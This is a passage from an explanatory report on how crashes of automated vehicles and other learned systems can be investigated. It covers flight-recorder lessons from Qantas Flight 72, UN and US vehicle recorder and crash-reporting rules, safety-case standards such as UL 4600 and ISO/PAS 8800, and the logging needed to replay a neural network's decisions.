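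The manufacturer had therefore run the decisive test on its own product, with its own tool. But the ATSB could compare the results with the elevator data and fault messages logged in flight, and the results were consistent with both. The match for the second dive is less convincing. It required at least four spikes, and a match is easier to find with that many spikes to adjust. One of them also had a value that the recorder didn't register until later in the flight.

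Many of the spikes were correct values that the unit's processor had labelled as the wrong parameter. Investigators never established exactly how this happened or what triggered it. The unit worked normally after being switched off and on again, had stored no fault messages, and passed extensive tests. The same failure had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in this unit. The ATSB judged that a software bug, a hardware fault, vibration and electromagnetic interference were all unlikely triggers. It could neither confirm nor exclude a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, and found it impracticable to test the units at a suitable facility.

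The ATSB also could not say exactly why Airbus had missed the weakness. Engineers had introduced it in 1991 or 1992, while correcting a different problem found in flight tests. Airbus told investigators that it had assumed the algorithm could cope with any fault in a single unit, but the ATSB found no sign that anyone had formally written this assumption into the specification or the safety assessment.

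Airbus still redesigned the algorithm so that such spikes could not cause a dive, whatever produced them. After Tempe, Uber similarly changed its tracking history to deal with the consequences of unstable labels without explaining the instability. In both cases, the part that engineers could fix consisted of rules people had written.

### The ethical black box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record their sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. They thought the public was unlikely to trust such machines without that transparency.

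In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2021), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues added a procedure to go with the device. In their example, a care robot should call for help if its elderly owner falls, but a neighbour finds the owner on the floor and the robot wandering about, and it hasn't called anyone. The log might show whether the robot detected the fall, but investigators would also need to interview witnesses and examine the robot's design, testing and supply. In 2022, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft open standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, which covers sensor data, actuator data and control decisions.

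For a robot that follows written rules, a record of its decisions may come close to an explanation. For a learned controller, the record would show what the system sensed and computed, but mostly not why. That would still be a large improvement on having no log at all. (Road vehicles have recorder rules of their own, covered under "Recorders required in automated vehicles".)

### How well the model transfers

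The recorders are harder to copy. The quick access recorder on Flight 72 had a 230-megabyte disk, which held data from seven flights. A single high-definition camera at 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes of uncompressed images every second, enough to fill that disk in just over a second. Designers of a learned system therefore can't simply adopt a list of 88 parameters, and have to decide which inputs to keep.

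A learned system also needs a more complete log than an airliner does, because investigators can infer much less of the missing data from its logic. The Qantas investigators could work with one reading in sixteen because they knew the algorithm and, for the first dive, had a single unknown duration to vary. A network that takes in camera images has millions of input values per frame, and small differences in them can change its output. If the images are missing, nobody can recover them by trying out possibilities until the simulated car brakes at the right moment.

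Certified flight software also stays the same for long periods. The faulty algorithm had been in service since 1992, and A330s and closely related A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with it, with one such dive. The ATSB could therefore make a meaningful estimate of the risk, at fewer than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ dives per flight hour. Driving software, by contrast, may change several times during one investigation. The safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if Waymo's cars only began passing school buses in autumn 2025, the miles they drove before then were evidence about the safety of different software.

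The institutions should transfer more easily, since independence, protected testimony and published reports don't depend on how the software works. The NTSB already applies much of this to road vehicles, but its recommendations are not binding. Koopman notes that the NTSB had rated NHTSA's and the Department of Transportation's responses to several recommendations, going back to 2015, as unacceptable. Koopman still values the recommendations because they give the whole industry lessons that one company would otherwise keep secret.

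Engineers can apply such a lesson more easily to a system whose algorithms they can read. Once Airbus knew about the spikes, it reviewed the algorithms its flight computers used to process other values from the same units, and found further limitations, most of them minor. A company that learns of a rival's perception failure can't check for the same flaw by reading its own network's parameters, so it has to devise tests that would provoke the flaw.

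## Recorders required in automated vehicles

Regulators require two kinds of recorder in cars, and both keep far less than an airliner's recorders, which run for the whole flight. An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle motion and restraint data around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records an automated driving system's status and events and, under newer rules, time-series data around a trigger. Engineers designed the EDR for cars with human drivers, so it does not record what a learned system perceived. The first DSSAD rules mostly required data that shows who was driving. The rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 are the first to cover some of what the system detected.

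### The event data recorder

In the US, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations doesn't require carmakers to fit an EDR, but it specifies what one must record if fitted. In the May 2024 version, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the recorder samples the car's change in velocity 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second after impact. It stores the speed, the throttle position and whether the brake was on twice a second for the five seconds before impact. It also stores whether the driver wore a seat belt and when the airbags fired. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted an amendment that lengthens the pre-crash recording to 20 seconds and raises its rate to ten samples a second.

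UN Regulation 160 is the equivalent for cars and vans in countries that use UN vehicle rules. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event from the data it covers. An EDR record alone therefore can't prove which crash it belongs to.

The bigger problem for pedestrian accidents is the trigger, which under both rules is basically a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a 2,300 kg car travelling at 63 km/h (39 mph, the impact speed in Tempe) hits an 80 kg person and carries the person along, the car slows by 63 × 80 / 2,380 ≈ 2 km/h, a quarter of the threshold. Regulation 160 adds other triggers, such as the firing of an airbag or of a pop-up bonnet that protects pedestrians, but the bonnet trigger helps only in cars that have such a bonnet. Chen and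 Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a study by the UK's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), warn that a conventional EDR may record nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

### Flags that show who was driving

The first binding DSSAD rules came with the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157*, which took effect in January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. The recorder must make an entry whenever one of these things happens:

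- Someone activates or deactivates the system. The entry gives the means of deactivation, such as a button or the driver's steering, braking or accelerating.
- The system asks the driver to take over, with the reason.
- The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input.
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends.
- The EDR triggers, or the system detects a collision.
- The system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example slowing to a stop because the driver hasn't responded.
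- The system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

Each entry includes the date, the time to within one second and an identifier for the software. If several events share a timestamp, the record must preserve their order.

These flags are good evidence about responsibility. In the crash into the house in Katy, Texas, the important question was whether the driver had overridden the software with the accelerator, and a flag with a reason attached shows this. Chen and Hynd point out that in Great Britain, whether the system was in control can decide who is legally liable. If it was, the company authorised to answer for it is liable, not the person in the car.

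But the flags explain very little about a perception error. For the Tempe crash, such a log would have shown that the system was active, that it detected a collision and perhaps that the operator took the wheel, but not that anyone was crossing the road.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, approved two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems in general. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

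Neither yet obliges a manufacturer to fit a recorder. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object first, and it will not bind a country that objects. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives a shorter estimate of about a month for the regulation to take effect.

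NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start its own process for putting some or all of a GTR into national law, and that a country that decides it can't must give its reasons in writing. American robotaxis will have to meet GTR 26's new recording requirements only if NHTSA turns them into a US rule.

The recording provisions are in an annex to each regulation, and most of their content comes from a working group on EDRs and DSSADs. The group's *DSSAD guidance document*, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, divides the data into two kinds. The recorder makes time-stamped entries for events such as activation and deactivation, fallback responses, and exits from the system's operational design domain (the roads and conditions it was designed for). When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, it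 also keeps time-series data, including the vehicle's motion and information from the sensors.

For a learned system, the most important parts of the time-series data are the visual images and the record of "detected objects", which is the system's estimate of what was around it. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed wording for the detected-objects record in February 2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs the group agreed on definitions that month. Drafts of both regulations had left the image requirement in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that is still undecided. A correction in April, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, and the drafters included that change in the texts for the June vote.

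Images are more valuable than object lists in one respect, because they don't depend on the system's interpretation. If the image shows a person but the object list is empty, investigators know that the system missed the person, which they couldn't learn from the object list alone.

Investigators will also need to get the data out. Under draft guidance on the new rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, anyone entitled to the data should be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. This would be an improvement on Tempe, where investigators needed Uber's help to read almost everything about the software. However, the guidance allows manufacturers to store the data off the vehicle. A record on a company's server is more likely to survive a vehicle fire, but investigators again have to trust the company that holds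 it.

In February the working group hadn't agreed on whether the storage must resist fire, a question aviation regulators settled for airliners long ago. It also put off deciding whether vehicles with automated driving systems need an EDR with its own requirements, because much of the content might duplicate the DSSAD. WP.29 expects at least two more rounds of amendments to the new regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

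The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its list of events resembles the one in Regulation 157, but it also requires the system to log requests it sends to a remote operator and the operator's replies. The query from the Waymo car in Austin and the agent's "No" would both belong in such a log. China has a mandatory recorder standard, GB 44497-2024, which took effect at the start of 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate told a UN meeting in January that the country's national regulation on automated driving builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

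### What the UK study recommended

The UK's Department for Transport commissioned Chen and Hynd's study to help it argue for particular data elements in the UN working group. TRL investigates collisions for research and for legal claims, and the researchers started from what such investigators need:

1. They listed the data available in an automated vehicle that might be useful.
2. With collision investigators, they sorted it into "must haves" and "nice to haves".
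3. They drafted a specification for each priority element, trying to keep the burden on manufacturers low.
4. They checked international standards and recommended practices to confirm that vehicles could supply the data as specified.
5. They worked out how investigators could combine the elements to compare what the system was meant to do with what it did.

They then wrote out plausible accidents to show why each element was necessary. This is a sensible way to design a recorder because it ties every item to a question somebody will ask, but investigators can only plan for failures they can imagine. Before the Tempe crash, few people would have thought to ask whether a perception system discards an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object.

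The study's event flags go a little beyond those in Regulation 157. One covers what the system did to prevent a takeover it classified as unsafe. The time-series data would include the user's status and control inputs, the operating environment, and the system's health and faults.

Regulators also have to decide whether a recorder should store the system's plans. Leaving them out would keep the record small and easier to standardise. Every car has a speed, and most driving systems can produce a list of objects, but companies' planners differ a great deal, and an end-to-end network may have no separate plan to store. Without a record of the plans, investigators who know what the system perceived and did can still rule out many explanations of what happened in between, but they can't always identify the right one. Several of the Tempe failures occurred in this stage between perception and action.

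### Disputes over windows and triggers

Manufacturers and suppliers have resisted longer and more frequent recording. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026), a statement from the European suppliers' association, welcomes the new regulations but warns that excessive data requirements would raise storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and create compliance bottlenecks. The objection about storage costs is serious for images but less persuasive for the numbers in an EDR. When the working group discussed the next version of Regulation 160 in March 2026, industry opposed sampling 10 times a second instead of twice, citing the implementation burden. Regulators said they needed the higher rate for reconstruction, and the group adopted it.

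SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary recommended practice known as J3197, recommends recording for 5 seconds before an event, as an event data recorder does, and recording up to 250 milliseconds of data from the impact and rollover sensors after the crash. It says no facts show that a longer recording before the event would change the outcome of any crash analysis. But it also says an automated driving system may be the only witness to a collision, which seems a good reason to record for longer.

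Later evidence favours longer recording windows. In May 2026 the UK's transport department showed the working group a case from an NTSB investigation, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. The car gave its driver three stages of alerts before the collision. The first lasted 5 seconds and the second 8, so the warnings began at least 13 seconds before the third stage. A 5-second or 7-second time series could miss the start of that sequence. Time-stamped flags would supply some of the missing information if the rules require one for each alert.

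The choice of trigger has been just as contentious, because a long recording window is useless if the recorder never starts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Time to collision is the distance between two road users divided by their closing speed, so such a trigger could capture a near miss. By March 2026 the working group had deferred near misses to a second phase, saying it needed to clarify the concept and what it would contribute to safety.

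Near misses provided much of the case for 25-hour cockpit recordings in aviation, which suggests that they are worth recording in automated vehicles too. But a recorder triggered by time to collision might still have kept only routine event flags when the Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus, because the car did not come close to hitting anyone.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), CLEPA and OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, objected to three triggers for lorries and buses taken from the existing EDR rule for heavy vehicles: the vehicle's last stop, the activation of a safety system and sudden deceleration. They argued that all three are unreliable signs of a crash, and that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that must be stored for months. They preferred to rely on the system detecting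 a collision, along with an airbag signal or some new independent trigger.

The concern about false alarms is reasonable, since buses brake hard every day. But a 20-tonne lorry that hits a pedestrian at 63 km/h slows by only about 0.25 km/h from the impact itself, too little to reach any crash threshold. The recorder would then depend on the driving system detecting the collision. A system that failed to detect the pedestrian might also fail to start the recording, leaving investigators without the time-series data in one of the cases where they most need it. An independent impact sensor would avoid this, if engineers can make one sensitive enough.

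### The new rules applied to Tempe

Regulation 185 would not have covered Uber's car, which was an experimental vehicle in a country that doesn't use UN type approval. The crash is still a good test of the record's contents, because the NTSB's reports explain most of what the software did.

The 7-second window would have included the first detection of Elaine Herzberg by Uber's system, 5.6 seconds before impact. With the 5 seconds in J3197, investigators would have seen most of the label changes but not the first detection. They could not have established how long before impact the system first detected something, which is one of the first things they would want to know. A recording that stops 250 milliseconds after impact would also have missed the operator's braking, which came 0.7 seconds after impact.

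The mandatory images might have added little in this case. Herzberg became visible in Uber's video only about 2 seconds before impact, so investigators would have needed the object data for anything earlier.

The object data would reveal changing labels only if it included the class that the software assigned to each object. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries mention definitions of detected objects and the precision of the recorded values, but not the assigned class. If the record gave only positions, investigators would see an object moving steadily across the road and a car that didn't slow down for it. They might well blame the planner for failing to respond to a pedestrian, when it had received a series of wrong predictions.

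If the recorder stored a class for each object, the sampling rate would also matter. Uber's software alternated between labelling Herzberg "vehicle" and "other" for 1.1 seconds. Two samples a second would give only two or three readings from that period and could easily make the label look stable, while ten a second would give about eleven. The record would also need a way to link successive detections of the same object. Uber's software treated Herzberg as a new object each time her label changed, so a log organised by the software's object numbers might show several short-lived objects instead of one person.

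An ordinary object list has no field for recording that the software discarded an object's past positions. If the recorder stored the system's estimate of each object's speed, investigators might notice that the estimate disappeared whenever the object's label changed, even though its position kept changing, which would be a strong clue. To confirm it, they would need either the predicted paths, which a recorder limited to perception and action might omit, or the design documents and source code. The NTSB could explain the discarded histories because it had Uber's description of the software's rules.

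Speed and brake data would show that Uber's car did not brake hard in the last 1.2 seconds. The system might not have recognised the emergency, or it might have recognised it and been delaying braking, and only a record of the internal decision can distinguish these explanations. The flag in Regulation 157 for the start of an emergency manoeuvre would not distinguish them reliably, because Uber's software was delaying the manoeuvre and might not have set the flag until the delay was over. Even with separate flags for the detection and the end of the delay, timestamps accurate to one second could not measure a one-second delay. Investigators would need both events in the time series, at a much finer resolution.

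A short addition to the rules could cover much of this by requiring a record of each object's class, estimated speed and predicted path, and a reason code whenever the system detects a hazard but withholds braking. A modular pipeline like Uber's can readily produce these outputs. For an end-to-end network, a regulator would first have to decide whether to make the manufacturer add readable outputs, and investigators would still have to check that the network's driving depended on them.

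The NTSB identified the operator's distraction throughout the trip as the probable cause. The evidence for this came from video of the whole drive and from streaming records, so even a perfect record of those 14 seconds would not have included it.

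## Field data and incident reporting in safety standards

An on-board recorder covers a few seconds around one crash. To learn whether the same fault had occurred on ordinary trips, investigators need data from the whole fleet and need to know what the company expected that data to look like. They can look for those expectations in the company's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

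### Assumptions that only driving can test

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For example, the claim that a car poses an acceptably low risk to pedestrians might depend on claims that it detects them in time, predicts where they will go and brakes hard enough. Test results might support the claims about detection and braking, while the claim about prediction also depends on an assumption, such as that people cross at crosswalks.

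Uber's software in Tempe made roughly this assumption, although the company's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers. Ordinary field data would have refuted it if someone had written the assumption down and been responsible for checking it.

Tests before deployment often miss such errors because the people who design the tests share the assumptions. The software also changes after deployment. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the UK's Department for Transport, Chapman (2022) argues that a single assessment at approval is not enough for vehicles whose software and map updates could drastically alter how safe they are.

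The report distinguishes lagging measures from leading ones. Lagging measures count harm that has already happened, such as collisions and airbag deployments. They produce few false alarms, but the events are too rare to support much statistical analysis. Leading measures count likely precursors, such as a short time to collision or an object that the system has trouble classifying. They cover many more situations, but most of these end harmlessly. Chapman recommends using both, and TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* also rejects relying on a single measure based on traffic safety statistics.

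### UL 4600

The US standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, the first safety standard specifically for fully autonomous vehicles, in April 2020. A third edition followed in March 2023. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard sets out what a good safety argument has to cover, including maintenance, incidents and encounters with emergency responders. It is not a test and does not prescribe technology.

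Under UL 4600, a developer should keep checking the safety case's argument after deployment. This means using field data to check whether the vehicles behave safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether the data itself looks as expected. If any of these checks fails, the developer should find the root cause, fix it and update the safety case.

The main tool for checking a safety case against field data is the safety performance indicator (SPI). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold that bears on a particular claim in the safety case. For example, a count of hard-braking events per thousand kilometres becomes an SPI only when the developer sets a limit and names the claim that comes into doubt if the fleet exceeds it.

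An SPI also differs from a monitor that shuts a car down when something goes wrong, because some violations are visible only across a fleet and in retrospect. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. One incident after 90 million km would be unremarkable, but one in the first million would be good reason to doubt that the rate is within the limit. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one incident that early would be 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%.

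The developer chooses the indicators and thresholds and has to justify them. The safety case therefore shows an accident investigator which dangers the company monitored, what levels it considered acceptable, and whether anyone acted when the data crossed a threshold.

### ISO/PAS 8800

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI components in road vehicles in December 2024. It covers hardware faults, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", in which a component's output isn't good enough for safety. For example, a network might run exactly as its engineers built it but label a person as a vehicle.

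The standard treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle, from requirements and design through checking to maintenance. Investigators looking into an error like the one in Tempe could then ask where the data went wrong. The requirements might never have mentioned people pushing bicycles, or they might have done so and the collection team found too few examples. (The records needed to answer this come up under "Tracing an error into the network and its training".)

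ISO/PAS 8800 also has parts on safety analysis and on measures during operation. The first covers how errors in an AI component could lead to dangerous behaviour and what might cause those errors. The second continues the safety work after the vehicle's release, so that evidence from the road can prompt a reassessment.

ISO sells the text, even though PAS stands for "publicly available specification". The free preview includes the table of contents, scope and definitions but not the detailed requirements, including what a company must record in operation and when it must investigate. A member of the public who hears that a car conforms to the standard therefore can't easily tell what evidence should exist after a crash.

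### An illustrative indicator

The numbers in this example are invented, and no standard prescribes them. A developer's safety case claims that the software can predict the paths of pedestrians and cyclists. Those predictions depend on the software's labels for these road users being reasonably stable.

- **Assumption:** The software changes such a person's label no more than 0.5 times per tracked kilometre. A tracked kilometre is one kilometre that the car drives while following one object that it labels as a pedestrian or cyclist at some point.
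- **Data:** The fleet logs each object's position and label over time, the distance driven and the software version. Engineers link sightings by position, because the software's own object numbers might change with the label.
- **Fleet threshold:** The fleet covers 2,000 tracked kilometres a week, so the assumption allows 1,000 changes. If changes were independent, the weekly count would have a standard deviation of √1,000 ≈ 32. A count of 1,095, three standard deviations above the limit, triggers an investigation.
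- **Single-object threshold:** Three label changes within three seconds for any one such object also trigger an investigation.

The Tempe crash shows why the developer needs both thresholds. Uber's software reclassified Elaine Herzberg at least six times while the car travelled about 107 metres, a rate of more than 50 changes per kilometre. Six extra changes would go unnoticed in a weekly total of 1,000 but would easily exceed the single-object threshold.

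Real label changes tend to come in bursts, so the weekly count would vary more than this calculation suggests. Engineers should therefore set the fleet threshold from past weekly counts. After an alarm, they would look for a common factor in the cases, such as pushed bicycles or a recent update, and check whether the label changes made the predicted paths less accurate. If the changes were harmless, the developer could raise the threshold, but it should record the old value and the reason for the change. Otherwise an investigator couldn't distinguish a justified revision from an attempt to silence the alarm.

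The indicator would also miss a classifier that is consistently wrong. If the software labels a person "vehicle" throughout, the label never changes, so the error is not counted. To catch such errors, people would have to review a sample of recordings and compare their own labels with the software's.

### Crash reports to NHTSA

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary, but NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, legally requires US companies to report crashes. It covers automated driving systems, including prototypes, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

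A company has five days from learning of a crash to report it if any of these things happened:

- Somebody died or went to hospital for treatment.
- A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- An airbag deployed.
- A vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved a car with an automated driving system.

For automated driving systems, companies must also send monthly reports of less serious crashes, including any likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage. A media report or a customer's allegation starts the reporting period, even if the company hasn't verified it. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

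The 2025 amendment relaxed the rules. Companies previously had one day to report deaths, hospital visits and crashes involving vulnerable road users, and had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. It estimates that the reporting takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. It also requests a three-year extension of the data collection.

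The longer deadline seems a modest loss, since companies usually contact NHTSA directly about serious crashes. The definition of a crash is a bigger limitation because it requires a physical impact. Waymo would have had to report the collision with the child in Santa Monica, but not the incident in Austin where its car passed the school bus. NHTSA can still investigate incidents without a crash, as it has done with Waymo's school bus violations, but it has to learn of them some other way.

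Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. They must justify each request and mark the passages of the narrative they want to withhold. These are among the fields outside researchers would most want. Without the version, for example, they cannot tell whether ten similar crashes involved the same software.

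Even an unredacted report contains little that would explain a learned system's decision. The order doesn't require sensor recordings, object labels, predicted paths or the company's own SPIs. The form does have a field for what data is available, which should help NHTSA decide what to request. Companies also don't have to report how far their fleets have driven, so a crash rate can't be calculated from the reports alone. Some reports have also gotten basic facts wrong. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash-data page that companies had reported automated driving systems as Level 2 systems, and vice versa.

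### Monitoring under UN Regulation 185

UN Regulation 185 combines the safety case and incident reporting in one set of rules. According to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's delegate explained that the new UN rules rely more on a company's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The related global regulation takes the same approach. Manufacturers must submit a safety case and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences once the vehicles are on the road, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

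The threshold for these occurrences is disputed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, objected that the draft's injury threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. It also objected to counting vehicles that need a tow, because minor sensor damage can leave an automated car undrivable. It recommended adopting the thresholds in NHTSA's order. The point about bandages is reasonable, but NHTSA's order also counts automated vehicles that are towed.

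The definitions also need revision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the UK gave the UN working group a list of drafting problems in October 2026, including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", undefined units, and reporting templates that divide the vehicle into damage areas differently. The European Commission proposed objective criteria for each class of occurrence, leading indicators, confidentiality rules for shared data and an explicit route from findings to corrective action. For buses and lorries, a Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would let manufacturers choose their own change-of-speed trigger for a critical occurrence, so two companies could report different crashes under the same rule.

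The Commission's research suggests that leading indicators can work, at least for human drivers. Researchers tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. But normal driving is so much more common than crashing that even a good indicator could produce mostly false alarms. Automated cars may also crash in different circumstances from human drivers.

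Authorities have little experience of running such a system. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described in-use safety assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational". UN delegates may adopt guidance in March 2027 on applying the new rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

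### Process rules and fixed data lists

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 regulate the process by which each company decides what could go wrong with its own design and how to watch for it. NHTSA's order requires every company to report the same facts. Regulation 185 combines the two approaches but puts more emphasis on process.

Process rules suit learned systems because the designs differ so much. Counting label changes makes sense for a modular pipeline like Uber's, but an end-to-end network may have no labels to count. A fixed list of requirements written for today's systems could easily cover the wrong things in a few years. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked the UN working group in October 2026 to consider whether end-to-end networks need their own requirements, citing the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and finding root causes after accidents.

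When a company chooses its own safety indicators and thresholds, outsiders have to trust its choices. It can pick a lenient threshold or an indicator that rarely changes, and comparing its count of violations with another company's is not very informative. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that process rules set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgment of the people applying them, and it thinks outside reviewers don't solve this problem. The Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation, but this criticism is sound. With a fixed list of events to report, a journalist can check a company's crash reports against police records without knowing anything about its software.

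A regulator could require every company to report a short fixed list of data, including crashes, distance driven and software version, and to declare its own indicators and thresholds in advance so that it can't choose a convenient threshold after seeing the data. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework* proposes something close to this for the UK, with regular reports on most monitoring data and an immediate report if an event invalidates the safety case. If Waymo's safety case had claimed that its cars never pass a school bus that is loading children, such a rule would have required Waymo to report the Austin incident immediately, even though the car hit nobody.

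## Choosing what to log and how long to keep it

A company could comply with every rule described so far and still be unable to recompute any decision its car made. Recomputing a decision means giving the same software the same inputs and getting the same output. Investigators who can do that can also change one input and see how it affects the output. The recorder rules require much less data than recomputation does, so developers have to decide for themselves what else to log, how long to keep it and who may look at it.

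### What a replay needs

| Record | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, raw or losslessly compressed | Did the sensors deliver a usable view of the person? |
| Calibration (each sensor's position, angle and lens correction) | Did the software put the object in the right place on the road? |
| Hashes of the model and code | Is this the software that was driving? |
| Configuration, including thresholds and map version | Was a particular feature or limit in force? |
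| Internal state, such as trackers and recurrent memory | What had the software carried over from earlier frames? |
| Random seeds | Did a random draw affect the choice? |
| Arrival time and order of messages | Which image did the planner use? |
| Outputs with their scores | Did the chosen label win clearly or by a hair? |
| Commands | Did the controller ask for braking? |
| Overrides and remote messages | Whose instruction was the car following? |
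| Actuator response | Did the brakes deliver what the controller commanded? |

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. In Tempe the NTSB knew the software's version number, but people assign version numbers, so two different files can have the same one. With a hash, investigators can check that the archived copy is the one that ran.

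The log should also record what actually ran, which may differ from what the engineers requested. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) describe asking a software library to run a network with a particular set of fast routines. The library gave no error but used its default routines instead. An investigator relying on the configuration file would have replayed the wrong computation.

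Internal state is easy to forget. Uber's path predictions in Tempe depended on whether the software still held Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. If a recording starts 15 seconds before a crash and the replay starts with an empty tracker, the first frames will come out differently, and the difference may persist. The recorder therefore has to save a snapshot of the state every few seconds, so that every clip can begin with one. (If the network keeps learning as it drives, its parameters belong in the snapshot too, as "Controllers that keep learning in operation" explains.)

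All of this data needs a common clock. If two sensors' clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, a car travelling at 39 mph will appear almost a metre out of place. *BATON* (2026), a dataset of everyday driving, shows that cheap equipment can solve this problem. A windscreen-mounted device records the road, the cabin, the car's motion and the messages on its internal network against a single clock, so nobody has to align the streams afterwards.

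Engineers may also want to log how busy the computer was, because an overloaded processor can deliver a detection late. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) describes a racing team that records processor load, memory use and network activity alongside the driving messages. But lossless recording also takes processor time, so it could compete with the driving software and change the timing that investigators want to know about. The team can limit this by spreading data sources over separate threads.

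### Why the same inputs can give different outputs

Even with a complete log, the replay may not match. One reason is arithmetic. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504:

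(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, −65,503 has no exact representation in the format and rounds back to −65,504, so the 1 disappears.

A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many small units and then combines their partial sums in an order that depends on the chip and its software library. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two Nvidia GPUs. One gave 0 and the other gave 0.0020, the right answer.

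A network's output can depend on the computing setup, but it is mostly not random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models repeatedly without special settings and got results identical to the last bit, as long as the GPU model, the weights, the software versions, the way the work was split among GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Separate GPUs of the same model also produced identical results. The exceptions were a few routines that use "atomic" additions, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and recording the configuration isn't enough to reproduce that order.

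Logging the random seed alone is not enough to reproduce an output. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, found that the same seed can give different images on a GPU because the result also depends on the batch. This should be less of a problem in a car, which usually processes the same number of camera images in every cycle, than on a language-model server, where the batch changes with traffic.

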